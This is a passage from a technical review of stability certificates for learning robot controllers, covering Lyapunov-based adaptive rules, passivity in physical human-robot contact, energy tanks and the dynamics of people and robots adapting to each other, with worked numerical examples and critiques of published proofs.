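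Lu and colleagues also reran a 2021 method by Dai and colleagues, which uses a slower but more accurate solver. They varied the masses, lengths and speeds to create 150 versions of the pendulum problem and 90 versions of a path-following problem for a wheeled vehicle. The table gives averages over successful cases only, and the times include training.

| Method | System | Success rate | Certified area / area searched | Time |
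|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | pendulum, 2 states | 99% | 31.3 / 64 | 2.5 minutes |
| Lu and colleagues | vehicle, 2 states | 97% | 1.35 / 2.56 | 1.6 minutes |
| Dai and colleagues | pendulum, 2 states | 69% | 30.8 / 64 | 92 minutes |
| Dai and colleagues | vehicle, 2 states | 29% | 0.81 / 2.56 | 3 hours |

The comparison is uneven because Lu and colleagues used an extra loss term that enlarges the region, and the older method was too slow to test with it. Without that term, their certified area for the pendulum averaged only 4.2.

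Results for larger systems are much weaker. Lu and colleagues trained functions for a spacecraft with four states and a planar model of a quadrotor with six, but their only evidence is that V fell along simulated paths from ten random starting points for each system. A grid as fine as the pendulum's would need about 4 × 10²¹ points for six states, and a seven-joint arm has fourteen states even without learning.

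Another kind of check requires less computation but does not provide certainty. Binny and colleagues draw random states from the workspace and score each by its worst violation of the conditions. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to infer how often other random states would pass. If the check succeeds, they can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of states meet the conditions. If no sampled state fails, 459 samples are enough to reach this conclusion in any number of dimensions, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01.

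The remaining 1 per cent can matter a great deal, because a robot does not visit states at random. In Binny and colleagues' two-dimensional workspace, which has an area of 4, that 1 per cent could be a disc of radius 0.11 around the target. Every successful motion would then have to enter the disc, and the certificate would not guarantee that any of them arrived. Binny and colleagues acknowledge that the polynomial method's guarantee of stability is absolute and global, while theirs is statistical and local. They also don't know the region of attraction, so a large push could move the hand to a place from which it doesn't return.

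Cirrincione and Fagiolini try to get a stronger result from random samples, a limit on the worst violation anywhere in the region. As printed, their formula adds a correction to the average violation in the sample, and the correction shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This would mean that with unlimited data the worst violation could never exceed the average, which is false if V rises in only a small part of the region. The formula would need to use the largest sampled violation instead of the average.

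Even then, the number of samples would be a problem. By Cirrincione and Fagiolini's rate, halving the correction takes 2^(d+2) times as many samples, where d is the number of quantities in the state. That is 4,096 times as many for their two-joint arm (d = 10) and 137 billion for their seven-joint arm (d = 35). They describe the bound as vacuous above ten dimensions.

### Weights that keep changing

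The plainest example of live learning in a network is a single connection that gets stronger when its input and output are active together. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed this idea for the brain in 1949. If the output is y = wx, the rule is

dw/dt = ηxy = ηx²w.

A stronger connection produces a stronger output, which strengthens the connection further, so a steady input makes the connection grow exponentially. With η = 0.01 per second and an input of 1, w doubles about every 69 seconds and is 400 times its starting size after ten minutes.

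Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja published in 1982, adds a decay term. For a list of inputs x and weights w, with y = wᵀx, the rule and its effect on the length of w are

dw/dt = ηy(x − yw)  and  d|w|²/dt = 2ηy²(1 − |w|²).

The weight vector grows if its length is below 1 and shrinks if it is above 1. It usually settles on the combination of inputs that varies most.

Bounded weights do not make a closed loop stable, however. Suppose the forearm's motor pushes back with y, so that dx/dt = x − wx, and the arm starts from a lean of 1 with w = 0.5 and η = 1. Under Hebb's rule, the lean peaks at 1.18 and then goes to zero, leaving w at 2.68. Further leans keep raising w, which reaches about 55 after 99 of them. Under Oja's rule, w rises towards 1 but never passes it, so the motor can at most cancel gravity, and the arm leans to 1.35 and stays there.

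Designers who want stability can instead derive the learning rule from a Lyapunov function. Let dx/dt = f(x) + u, and let the controller be u = −kx − Φ(x, θ), where k is a fixed gain. If θ̃ = θ* − θ is the weight error, then

Φ(x, θ*) − Φ(x, θ) = Φ′θ̃ + r.

Here Φ′ lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight, and r is a remainder that grows roughly with the square of the weight error. With V = x²/2 + |θ̃|²/(2γ), the rate of change is

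dV/dt = −kx² + xΦ′θ̃ + x(r + ε) − θ̃ᵀ(dθ/dt)/γ.

The rule dθ/dt = γΦ′ᵀx makes the second and last terms cancel. For the one-unit network, it becomes

dw₂/dt = γx tanh(w₁x)  and  dw₁/dt = γx²w₂/cosh²(w₁x).

Ordinary network training uses the same slopes, but multiplies them by the error in a predicted output instead of by the robot's deviation x.

The remaining term, x(r + ε), can be positive or negative. If r were zero, ε at most 0.1 and k equal to 2, V would be certain to fall only when |x| was above 0.05. When |x| was smaller, the weights could drift, as the forearm's gain did under a steady push. Designers often add leakage and projection, which keep the weight error, and therefore r, bounded. This usually limits how large the errors can remain.

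Patil's proof covers a version of this method that learns a model of a robot while a separate controller runs the robot. The method stores short segments of past motion, predicts each one from its starting point, and uses the prediction errors to correct the weights. This avoids estimating accelerations from noisy speed measurements, which concurrent learning often requires. The proof's V contains only the weight error, and the proof assumes that the robot's state stays bounded, so the certificate applies to the learning and does not show that the robot's motion is stable.

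Patil tested the new method in simulation on networks with 73 to 162 weights, using 60 seconds of data. On a pendulum, the error of its one-second predictions was 0.035 times the normal variation with clean measurements and 0.038 with noisy ones. For a concurrent-learning method that estimated accelerations, noise raised the error from 0.195 to 1.64. On a cart balancing a pole, the new method's error with noise was 0.30, and the next-best method's was 0.74. The new method was less successful on the acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint. Its error there with clean data was slightly higher than the untrained network's (1.55 against 1.52). None of the methods learned to predict the motion of a six-link swimmer, for which the network had 356 weights.

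The guarantee about the weights is weak unless the data are varied. Without varied data, the proven limit on the weight error is essentially no tighter than the one projection already imposes, and Patil notes that no learning rule could do better. In a test with 25 weights whose correct values were known, the error in the directions that the data excited fell to 27 per cent of its starting value, but the total error stayed at about 80 per cent. Patil chose the gains for performance and reports that learning stayed stable well below the theorem's thresholds, so the simulations are stronger evidence for the method than for the proof.

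Matsuno and Cheah include the robot's tracking error in V. Their network learns how joint speeds determine hand velocity on a robot whose geometry is unknown. To train each inner layer, they give it temporary output weights so that it makes its own estimate of the hand's position, then update it using the error in that estimate. Each update also includes a leakage term proportional to the error. In one version, errors below 1 millimetre count as zero, which stops both learning and leakage.

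They tested this on a UR5e industrial arm, using a network with three hidden layers of 24 units. They first trained the network on data from around a home position. The arm then moved to a new area about 0.8 metres away and followed a figure of eight while the weights kept changing. The tracking error fell towards the 1-millimetre bound, and it fell further when they removed the bound. They did not report the same test with frozen weights, so it is unclear how much live learning helped.

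The theorem almost certainly doesn't cover this experiment. It requires a corrective velocity large enough to outweigh all of the network's errors, and the experiment used 1 millimetre per second. With the experiment's other settings, that value would meet the condition only if the 576 ideal weights in one layer had a typical size below about 0.0015, which is implausible for a useful network. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the arm can be stable without meeting it. The design also assumes that the motors deliver the joint speeds the controller commands, which is another form of the perfect executor assumption.

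### When a certificate lapses

A stability certificate applies to a particular closed loop. With θ frozen at 2, the forearm obeys dx/dt = −x, and V = x²/2 falls at every nonzero lean. If an update lowers θ to 0.9, V rises and the old certificate no longer applies, even if the training loss is low.

A small enough update can leave the certificate valid. If V falls at a rate of m in some state and has slope |∇V| there, it keeps falling as long as the update changes the state's velocity by less than m/|∇V|. For the forearm with θ at 2, this limit is |x|. It shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, so an update that adds even a small constant push there breaks the certificate and moves the arm's resting point. The update must stay within the limit at every state in the region, and checking this for a network can be as hard as checking the original certificate.

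Rechecking every new version is practical if updates are rare. In the table above, training and checking took minutes or hours for systems with only two states, which is far too slow for an exoskeleton like OLIVE. One alternative is to use a single V that works for a range of weights, as x²/2 does for every θ above 1. Another is to allow an update only when the state is small enough for the new controller, as Saccani and colleagues do.

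The remaining option is to include the learning rule in the proof, as Slotine and Li did. The proof then covers both the robot and its learning rule, so it remains valid as the weights change. It no longer applies if an engineer changes the rule, for example by adding a new term to the loss. It also doesn't show that the robot would be stable if someone froze the weights at a given moment.

Quan and Li (2026), in *L-Learning*, leave part of the learning out of their proof. Their network learns a robot's energy function, from which they derive an estimated inertia matrix D̂ and a controller similar to Slotine and Li's. The Lyapunov function is

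V = ½sᵀD̂s + ½zᵀAz,

where s is the speed error, A is a fixed matrix, and z is the error in an estimate of the total model error d. Because D̂ comes from the network, V changes when the weights do. For a single joint with s = 2, a training step that raises D̂ from 1 to 1.5 raises the first term from 2 to 3, although the arm has not moved. The usual cancellation accounts for changes in inertia caused by the arm's motion, but not for changes caused by training. Quan and Li also assume that d is almost constant, even though it depends on the joints' speeds and accelerations and changes with every update. Their proof therefore fits a frozen model with a slowly varying error better than a model that is still learning.

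Cirrincione and Fagiolini use a learned V to filter the robot's commands. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward, adds torque to Slotine and Li's controller. The filter requires dV/dt + αV ≤ 0. Because torque enters the robot's equations linearly, this condition has the form bᵀτ ≤ c. If the proposed torque τ₀ violates it, the filter applies the nearest torque that doesn't:

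τ = τ₀ − (bᵀτ₀ − c)b/|b|².

For a single joint, an excess of 5 over the limit requires a correction of 2.5 when b is 2, but 250 when b is 0.02. If b is zero, the torque does not affect V, and the filter works only if V is already falling fast enough.

In simulations of a two-joint arm carrying 0.4 kilograms, the filtered controller had an average tracking error of 0.247 radians, 41 per cent lower than the 0.417 radians with Slotine and Li's controller alone. With five times the friction, the error was 24 per cent lower. With no load and normal friction, however, the filtered controller raised the error from 0.50 to 22.1 radians, which Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute partly to very small values of b. With loads of 0.8 kilograms or more, it raised the error by 23 to 39 per cent.

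The proof of stability doesn't explain the good results. To allow for an imperfect model of the arm, the proof requires a safety margin in the filter, and the margin tested made tracking 6 to 13 per cent worse than the standard controller's. The theorem also can't apply to the moving target in the tests. Its Lyapunov function V is zero only when the joint angles and tracking errors are all zero, so if its premises held, both would go to zero. They couldn't both do so, because the target kept swinging by up to half a radian.

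The learned V was also specific to the policy it had trained with. On a simulated seven-joint arm, Cirrincione and Fagiolini trained V and the policy together from scratch, and the filter intervened in 36 per cent of steps. When they resumed training from an earlier version, with nine variations of the reward and test conditions, the filter intervened in about 70 per cent of steps each time, and the final tracking error was 8 to 13 per cent higher. V had adapted to the old policy, so the filter penalised departures from it. Cirrincione and Fagiolini recommend training the certificate from scratch whenever the reward or the structure of the task changes.

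## Physical contact between a robot and a person

When a person touches a robot, the contact changes the closed loop, so it can invalidate a stability certificate just as an update to the robot's learned weights can. The person adds mass, stiffness and damping, and sometimes energy. Engineers can't model in advance everyone who might touch the robot, so they have looked for a property of the robot alone that keeps contact stable.

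### Two stable systems, joined

Hogan, in *Interaction Stability*, gives the example of a robot with integral action, which means that its motor keeps pushing harder for as long as the robot is off target. Let x be the distance from the target and F the force from outside:

m d²x/dt² + b dx/dt + kx + h∫x dt = F.

This robot is stable when the product of its damping b and stiffness k exceeds the product of its integral gain h and mass m. For example, if m is 1 kg, b is 20 N·s/m, k is 100 N/m and h is 1,000 N/(m·s), then bk is 2,000 and hm is 1,000, and after a push the swings halve in size about every 0.6 seconds.

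Suppose a therapist straps this robot to a patient's limp arm, which hangs in a long sling and behaves like 2 kilograms on a spring of 10 newtons per metre, with damping of 2. Like the robot, the arm comes to rest after a push when it is on its own. Joining the two raises m to 3, b to 22 and k to 110. The pair is unstable because bk, at 2,420, is now less than hm, at 3,000. It swings about once a second, and the swings double in size roughly every two seconds.

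Hogan's remedy is impedance control, which makes the robot respond to contact like a passive physical object.

### Impedance, admittance and passivity

The impedance of a body is the relation between the motion imposed on it and the force with which it responds. For a mass on a spring with a damper, the force divided by the velocity is

Z(s) = ms + b + k/s.

Admittance is the inverse of impedance, 1/Z, and gives the motion that results from a force. An impedance controller measures motion and commands force, so the robot behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its target. An admittance controller measures force and commands motion. *Variable Impedance Control and Learning* (Abu-Dakka and Saveriano, 2020) recommends admittance control for robots that don't accept torque commands. *Compliance while resisting* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that it also suits large robots and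 those with a lot of friction, whereas impedance control needs an accurate model of the robot.

Passivity, which helped to prove adaptive controllers stable, is here a limit on energy. If v is the robot's velocity at the point of contact, Fv is the power flowing into the robot. The robot is passive if

∫Fv dt ≥ −E₀, from the start to any later time,

where E₀ is the energy it stored at the start. When two passive bodies touch, the power that leaves one enters the other, so their total stored energy can't rise. This argument works for nonlinear bodies too.

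Colgate and Hogan (1988), in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, proved the converse for linear systems with a single contact: a robot that is stable with every passive partner must itself be passive. Stable here means that disturbances do not grow, though they may persist, because two frictionless systems can oscillate forever. A linear robot is passive if it is stable alone and, at every frequency, the contact force is at most 90 degrees (a quarter of a cycle) ahead of or behind the velocity. Two passive partners together can therefore shift a signal by at most 180 degrees, the point at which a correction starts to push the wrong way. If the robot exceeds 90 degrees at some frequency, some mass or spring will make the pair unstable.

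The robot with integral action fails this test because its effective damping at frequency ω, b − h/ω², is negative below 7.1 radians per second, or 1.1 swings per second. When strapped to the patient's arm, it swings at 6.5 radians per second, where its force lags the velocity by 114 degrees. It therefore supplies more energy in every swing than the arm's light damping can absorb.

The criterion also rules out a linear robot that holds exactly still under a constant push, which designers often want. A passive linear robot has to give way by some distance, as a spring does. Holding still requires integral action or an equivalent, which takes the phase past 90 degrees in slow movements. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (Cao and Tang, 2026) presents a controller that estimates the outside force and cancels it. On a UR5e industrial arm with a 1.5-kilogram weight, the estimate cut the remaining position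 error from 1.5 to 0.023 millimetres. Such a controller can't be passive while it behaves linearly. When a person pushed the tool with 12 to 24 newtons, the largest error came after the person let go, because the controller was still cancelling a push that had ended. The effect was small on this arm, with an error of at most 1.8 millimetres.

### How passive a person is

The theorem's guarantee holds only to the extent that the person is passive. When experimenters nudge the hand of a seated person, the arm typically resists with a stiffness of roughly 100 to 500 newtons per metre, damping of perhaps 10 to 40 newton-seconds per metre, and an effective mass of one or two kilograms. These values depend on posture and direction, and tensing the muscles can multiply the stiffness. A resting arm therefore behaves roughly like an ordinary mass, spring and damper. It can even steady a robot. If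 someone whose arm had a stiffness of 200, damping of 20 and an effective mass of 1.5 kilograms gripped the robot with integral action, bk would be 12,000 and hm would be 2,500.

A firm grip can make a robot less stable. *On the Analysis of Stability, Sensitivity and Transparency in Variable Admittance Control* (Tebaldi, Onfiani and Biagiotti, 2025) reviews earlier analyses in which a stiffer arm left fewer stable settings for the robot. One reason is delay. Suppose a person pushes with a force of F newtons, an admittance controller commands a velocity of F/20 metres per second, and the robot carries out each command 0.05 seconds late. If the hand acts as a pure spring, the person and robot are stable together up to a stiffness of 628 newtons per metre. The robot stays stable with a relaxed arm at 300 newtons per metre but oscillates with a tense one at 900. People tend to tense their muscles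 for precise work, which is when a shaking robot does most harm. Doubling the controller's damping, the 20 in F/20, would keep the robot stable with the tense arm too, but the person would have to push twice as hard to move it at the same speed.

Tebaldi and colleagues tested a similar mechanism on a Franka arm whose handle follows a fixed path. They modelled the person as a spring and damper. Without delay, their model was always stable. With enough delay and a low enough virtual mass and damping, it predicted an oscillation that grows until the motors reach their speed limit and then stays at about that size. The real arm also oscillated when the virtual mass and damping were low, which supports modelling a hand on a handle as a spring and damper.

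A passive robot would tolerate any fixed arm stiffness, tense or relaxed, but people also do things that springs and dampers cannot:

- They change their stiffness. Tensing a muscle while it is stretched puts energy into the contact.
- They have reflexes, which act late. A reflex that adds a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre after 0.05 seconds also subtracts up to 200 × 0.05 = 10 newton-seconds per metre of damping. An arm with damping of 20 remains passive, but if the reflex were 500 newtons per metre it would not.
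- They push on purpose. Engineers usually treat a voluntary push as an outside force added to a passive arm. This is reasonable if the push doesn't depend on what the robot does, but people watch the robot and respond, and they change their strategy over time.

A robot can also lose and regain contact with a person. In *Interactive Force-Impedance Control*, Shao, Endo and colleagues (2025) used a KUKA medical arm to press an ultrasound probe against a surface with a force of 3 newtons. They compared their controller with an older one whose safety argument depends on the environment being passive. When an operator pushed the robot away from a soft artificial body part, the older controller kept acting to restore the force, and the probe bounced repeatedly. On a real human arm, sudden upward movements sometimes broke the contact. The older controller then made the robot jump, and the robot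 occasionally exceeded 0.3 metres per second and triggered a safety stop. With the new controller, the robot did not jump or trigger a safety stop.

These experiments show that a person can't always be treated as passive, even in ordinary use. They don't contradict the passivity theorem, because the older controller did limit the energy that the robot added, as its proof guarantees, and the rest of the energy came from the person.

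### Learning to be stiffer

A virtual spring of stiffness K stretched by x stores ½Kx² of energy. At a stretch of 0.1 metres, that is 1 joule for a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and 5 joules for 1,000. If a robot learns to raise its stiffness from 200 to 1,000 while someone holds it 0.1 metres from its target, the update adds 4 joules without the person doing any more work. Without friction, 4 joules would accelerate a 4-kilogram arm from rest to 1.4 metres per second.

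Such updates are likely because a learning rule that reduces tracking error tends to stiffen the robot most when it is furthest from its target. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano describe a rule that sets each joint's stiffness to a small constant plus a multiple of the squared error. Under this rule, a joint becomes stiffer when a person pulls it away from its path.

For a robot with mass m, damping b and stiffness K, the stored energy changes at the rate

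dV/dt = Fv − bv² + ½(dK/dt)x².

The person supplies energy at the rate Fv, and damping removes it at the rate bv². Only a change in the stiffness K can break passivity, and only if K rises while the spring is stretched. Softening a stretched spring removes energy, and changing the stiffness of an unstretched one has no immediate effect. The simplest precaution is therefore to update the stiffness only when the robot is at its target, where the spring is unstretched. This is also the least practical precaution, because someone may be holding the robot away from the target when the stiffness needs to change.

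Some limits on stiffening guarantee stability but not passivity. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano describe conditions that a designer can check before the robot moves, whatever state it will be in. For a single mass with constant damping, one can use

V = ½m(v + bx/m)² + ½Kx²,

which never rises in the absence of outside forces if dK/dt is at most 2bK/m. With a mass of 4 kilograms and damping of 40, the stiffness may grow from 200 to 1,000 in 0.08 seconds. The arm is then provably stable when nobody touches it. But if a person is holding it 0.1 metres from the target, it still gains the 4 joules. When the person lets go, the arm reaches about 1.0 metre per second, compared with 0.3 at the original stiffness.

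### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a number in the controller's memory that records how much energy the controller may still spend. Many tanks earn credit when damping removes energy from the robot and spend it when the stiffness rises. Cao and Tang's version works on a force instead of a stiffness. At each time step of length T, it does the following:

1. The controller proposes a force F₀. If the force pushes along with the motion, it would deliver a power of P₀ = F₀v. If it opposes the motion, it costs nothing.
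2. The tank compares P₀ with the power it can afford, which is (E − E_min)/T plus any allowance for work the person is doing. E is the tank's present content and E_min its lowest permitted level.
3. If P₀ is too large, the controller scales the force down until the power fits. Otherwise it applies the force unchanged.
4. The tank subtracts the energy spent, adds the person's allowance, and discards anything above its upper limit.

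Suppose the tank is 0.5 joules above its minimum, and the controller pushes with 20 newtons on a tool moving at 0.25 metres per second. This takes 5 watts, so the tank lasts for a tenth of a second. After that, the force may only resist the motion. In Cao and Tang's default setting, the person's work adds no energy to the tank, so nothing refills it. A designer can let some of that work refill the tank, but then a person who guides the robot for a while also gives it energy to use later.

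The method has an advantage for learning because it limits any proposed force, including one from a neural network with no identifiable stiffness. The proof does not depend on how the force was computed.

The guarantee is narrow, however. Cao and Tang call it "a channel-level certificate, not a full-port passivity proof". Their tank accounts only for the predictive force that moves the tool from place to place, and leaves out the torques that cancel gravity, turn the tool and position the spare joint. Each of these may be harmless alone, but the torque that turns the tool can also push it sideways, because the arm's mass links the two motions. Cao and Tang say that the tank does not guarantee stability with an arbitrary passive partner. Their experiments on the UR5e are good evidence for accurate positioning under load, but Cao and Tang report no hardware test of the tank.

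A tank that covered every channel could still allow a violent movement. A full tank of 4 joules would permit the whole jump in stiffness from 200 to 1,000, and even 1 joule is enough to move a 4-kilogram arm at 0.7 metres per second. The robot would still be passive, because a passive system can return energy that it received or stored earlier.

Shao and colleagues address this by splitting each energy tank into two chambers. One holds an ordinary energy budget for the task. The other holds only 0.1 joules and drains almost at once when the person's power exceeds a threshold, set at 0.05 watts in the ultrasound tests. The controller then stops pressing, and it recovers over about two seconds after the disturbance ends. Their robot therefore stayed steady when the arm moved away from the probe.

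Draining an energy tank, which is a number in memory, switches off a controller that would have added energy to the robot, but it does not remove the energy the robot already has. In simulation, Shao and colleagues used between 0.1 and 2 joules of work to lift the robot from a table, then let it fall back. Their controller produced smaller impacts than the older one up to about 1.4 joules. Above that, the robot sometimes hit the table more gently under the older controller, because that controller's single tank was empty, but it could not resume pressing afterwards. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cap the robot's kinetic energy and that large impacts remain possible.

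### Stiffening only as fast as damping allows

Another solution is to save nothing. Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, allow the stiffness to rise only with the energy that damping is removing at that moment. For one direction of motion, this means

½(dK/dt)x² ≤ bv².

At a stretch of 0.1 metres, a speed of 0.1 metres per second and damping of 40, the stiffness may rise by at most 80 newtons per metre each second, so going from 200 to 1,000 would take at least ten seconds. If the robot is stretched but still, the stiffness must not rise at all.

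A second version of the method accepts the new stiffness immediately but reduces the stretch that the virtual spring acts on, as if through a lever. If the stiffness jumps from 200 to 1,000, the controller multiplies the stretch by √(200/1,000), or 0.45. The spring still stores 1 joule and pulls with 20 newtons, so a person holding the robot feels no jump. As the robot moves and damping removes energy, the controller gradually restores the full stretch. This version preserves the balance between the stiffnesses in different directions, but unlike limiting the rate of stiffening, it can also weaken directions where no change was requested.

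Mühlbauer and colleagues tested both versions on a real seven-joint arm. The arm met a hard surface while its target moved further away, and then the controller requested a sudden increase in stiffness. Because the arm was blocked, the increase had to wait until it moved again about two seconds later. Over ten runs, these were the average amounts of energy that broke their passivity condition:

| Method | Energy added, joules |
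|---|---|
| No protection | 1.75 |
| Energy tank | 1.17 |
| Time-domain passivity control | 1.01 |
| Limit on spring stretch | 0.016 |
| Limit on rate of stiffening | 0.015 |

Time-domain passivity control adds damping whenever it detects surplus energy. The comparison puts the tank at some disadvantage, because the tank is designed to release energy it stored earlier and the condition used here doesn't count stored energy. But the tank also caused problems a person would notice. It allowed a fast movement when the controller switched on, and it switched the spring on and off rapidly when it ran empty.

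A robot that saves no energy can't start moving from rest by itself. In one test, it moved towards its target only after a push of 10 newtons. This is acceptable when a person is guiding the robot. For a test in which the robot had to move unaided, Mühlbauer and colleagues gave it 0.2 joules of energy at the start.

Their condition also allows learning to add energy, because it treats the work done by moving the target as energy supplied from outside, like a push from the person. A program that learns where the robot should go can stretch the spring while the certificate remains valid. For example, moving the target 0.1 metres from a blocked robot with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre adds 5 joules. Learned stiffness and learned targets therefore need separate limits.

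### Noticing the person

A robot that can recognise human contact could yield to it and stay stiff the rest of the time, but a hand pressing down on the robot produces forces much like those of a weight. *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (Jaszczuk, Perdikaris and Figueroa, 2026) describes a network trained to tell the two apart from a quarter of a second of force measurements and a three-dimensional camera image. If the network detects human contact, the controller lowers its damping and stops updating its estimate of the load. Otherwise, the controller raises the damping, which in this design also drives the arm harder along its planned path, and compensates for any weight the arm is carrying.

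Three people pushed a Franka arm in tests lasting just over an hour. The controller was in its yielding mode for 95.6 per cent of the 17,711 measurements taken during contact, compared with 73.0 per cent for a method that used force alone. The difference was largest for vertical pushes without a load, where the figures were 93.8 and 25.1 per cent. In separate tests with loads of up to 0.9 kilograms, the average position error after a push was 0.67 centimetres, less than half that of a controller that was always stiff.

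The remaining 4.4 per cent matters more for safety. The measurements were 80 milliseconds apart, so the robot was in the wrong mode for a total of about one minute out of 24 minutes of contact. In the wrong mode, it may treat a hand as a load and push back.

The controller also violates its passivity condition for less than 0.03 seconds when the damping rises quickly. Jaszczuk and colleagues say this does no harm because the controller waits about 0.4 seconds after the last detected contact before it stiffens, so nobody is touching the robot by then. If the network misses a continuing contact for longer than that, however, the damping rises while the person's hand is still on the arm. The measured success rate makes this unlikely at any given moment, but a passivity proof is supposed to hold even when the network misses a contact.

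Passivity also does not prevent some kinds of harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* that passive controllers generally do not ensure that a robot avoids collisions or respects its joint limits. They add constraints that keep the robot in states from which it can brake without hitting anything. The check for collisions between the robot's own parts is a trained network that was right in 99.27 per cent of test cases, so this protection is also statistical. How hard a robot may press on a person is a separate matter, subject to legal limits.

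### What passivity costs

Buerger (2007) argues in *Relaxing passivity for human-robot interaction* that designing for passivity often limits performance unacceptably. Robots that exert large forces tend to have heavy motors and gears, so their controllers are designed to reduce how much of the machine's mass the person feels. A simple calculation shows that passivity allows little of this reduction.

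Take a robot with a mass of 10 kilograms and damping of 20. A sensor measures the person's force, and the motor adds G times that force after a lag of 0.005 seconds. In slow movements the robot feels like a mass of 10/(1 + G), so a G of 4 makes it feel like 2 kilograms. But its impedance is

Z(s) = (10s + 20)(0.005s + 1)/(0.005s + 1 + G),

and this stays within 90 degrees at every frequency only if G is at most 0.01. A passive version could hide about 1 per cent of its mass. With G at 4, the robot gives out energy in any shaking faster than 3.6 cycles per second.

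A person could still hold the robot safely. If the person's arm is modelled as a spring with damping of 10, the arm and the robot with G at 4 are stable together for any arm stiffness up to about 3,570 newtons per metre, far above the usual range for a hand. The robot fails the passivity condition because that condition also requires stability against objects much stiffer than a person, such as the edge of a steel table.

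Buerger's alternative uses limited knowledge of human dynamics to improve performance. Designers of some machines have little choice but to use such knowledge. An exoskeleton that multiplies its wearer's strength, for example, cannot be passive because it must add energy to the contact. He, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Complex Stiffness Model of Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, find that the stiffness of the wearer's joints is important to the stability of such machines. Designers can measure this stiffness in one wearer over the range of tension they expect, and the exoskeleton stays attached to that person while in use.

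Contact is less predictable for a robot arm in a workshop or home. The arm may touch a stranger's tense arm, a child, or a hand braced against a wall, and someone may lean it against a table. A designer would have to measure such a wide range of impedances that it is more sensible to require passivity, even if this reduces performance somewhat.

Learning strengthens the case for an energy limit. A designer who relies on a stability margin based on arm measurements would have to recalculate it for every setting that learning might reach. With the 0.005-second lag, for example, raising G from 4 to 20 lowers the highest safe arm stiffness from 3,570 to about 2,340 newtons per metre. A tank or a limit on stiffening can work regardless of what the robot has learned, provided it accounts for every path by which the robot can deliver energy to the person.

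## People and robots that adapt to each other

Passivity limits the energy a robot can give a person, but it does not determine what the two learn from each other. People move differently when a robot helps them, and a robot that learns from them then adjusts to the difference. This co-adaptation can be unstable even if each partner would learn well alone.

### Correcting the same error twice

Suppose a person and a robot carry a table, and the person's end is 10 centimetres too high. Let h be the height of the person's end and m the height of the robot's end, so the shared error is e = h − m. At each step the person lowers one end by a fraction a of the error, and the robot raises the other by a fraction b:

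e(next) = (1 − a − b)e.

If the person corrects by a = 1.1 times the error at each step and the robot holds still, the error is multiplied by −0.1 each time, so a tilt of 10 centimetres goes to −1 and then to 0.1. A robot with b = 1.1 would do equally well if the person held still. When both correct at once, the factor is −1.2. The tilt goes from 10 to −12, 14.4 and −17.3, and after ten steps it is 62 centimetres. With a = b = 1, either partner alone would remove the tilt in one step, but together they reverse it at every step without reducing it.

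The table levels out only if a + b is between 0 and 2, and the designer can choose only b. If a ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 across people, b must stay below 1.1. With b = 0.5, the factor is between 0.3 and −0.4, so the table levels quickly for everyone in that range. It also works for the robot to wait until the person finishes and then measure the tilt again. Two corrections of 1.1, made in turn, multiply the error by 0.01.

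### Two learners with different costs

Partners do not always try to reduce the same error. In general, let the person's cost be c_H(h, m) and the robot's be c_M(h, m), and let each partner move down the slope of its own cost:

h(next) = h − η ∂c_H/∂h,  m(next) = m − η ∂c_M/∂m.

This is gradient play. Near a resting point, its stability depends on the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how each slope changes with each partner's action:

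J = [ ∂²c_H/∂h²  ∂²c_H/∂h∂m ; ∂²c_M/∂m∂h  ∂²c_M/∂m² ].

The pair converges if |1 − ηλ| < 1 for every eigenvalue λ of J. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches some direction, and complex eigenvalues mean that it also rotates. For an eigenvalue p ± iq with positive p, the condition is

η < 2p/(p² + q²),

and if p is zero or negative, no step size works.

For the table, both costs are ½(h − m)², and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 gives the limit η < 1, which matches the limit of 2 on a + b. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to both ends rising together. The tilt gives no information about height, so the table can drift up or down while staying level, just as the two motor estimates drifted when the speed was constant.

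Rotation appears when the partners' interests conflict. Suppose a person and a robot share a corridor, with h and m now their distances to the right of its centre. The person's cost is hm, which is low when they are on opposite sides. The robot is programmed to stay on the person's side, so its cost is −hm. The rules become

h(next) = h − ηm,  m(next) = m + ηh,

and each step multiplies h² + m² by 1 + η². The pair spirals outward for every positive step size. With η = 0.1 the distance from the centre doubles about every 139 steps, and with η = 0.01 about every 13,900. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) proves that such games diverge with unequal step sizes too, so slowing only one partner would not help.

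Taking turns helps less here than it did with the table. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that alternating steps keep the pair bounded, but the pair keeps circling. Adding a small penalty for distance from the centre makes convergence possible. If each partner's penalty is 0.05 times the square of its own distance, the eigenvalues are 0.1 ± i, and the pair converges for any η below about 0.2. With a conflict ten times as strong, the limit falls to 0.002. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) describes the same difficulty in pairs of neural networks that train against each other, where eigenvalues with large imaginary parts can require extremely small steps.

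Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*, warn that people and machines may cycle endlessly or converge to points that are not optimal. A resting point can even be the person's worst choice. Let the person's cost be −½h² + 2hm and the robot's 1.5m² − 2hm. With the robot fixed at m = 0, the person's cost is highest at h = 0, and any move would lower it. But when the person moves, the robot moves two thirds as far in the same direction, which raises the person's cost above its value at zero, so the person comes back. If both adapt by gradient descent, the pair converges to zero because both eigenvalues of the Jacobian of their cost gradients are 1.

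This outcome also depends on the partners' relative learning speeds. If the robot learns less than a third as fast as the person, it follows too slowly and the pair becomes unstable, moving away from zero. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (Chasnov, 2024) analyses both effects.

### Learning from a push

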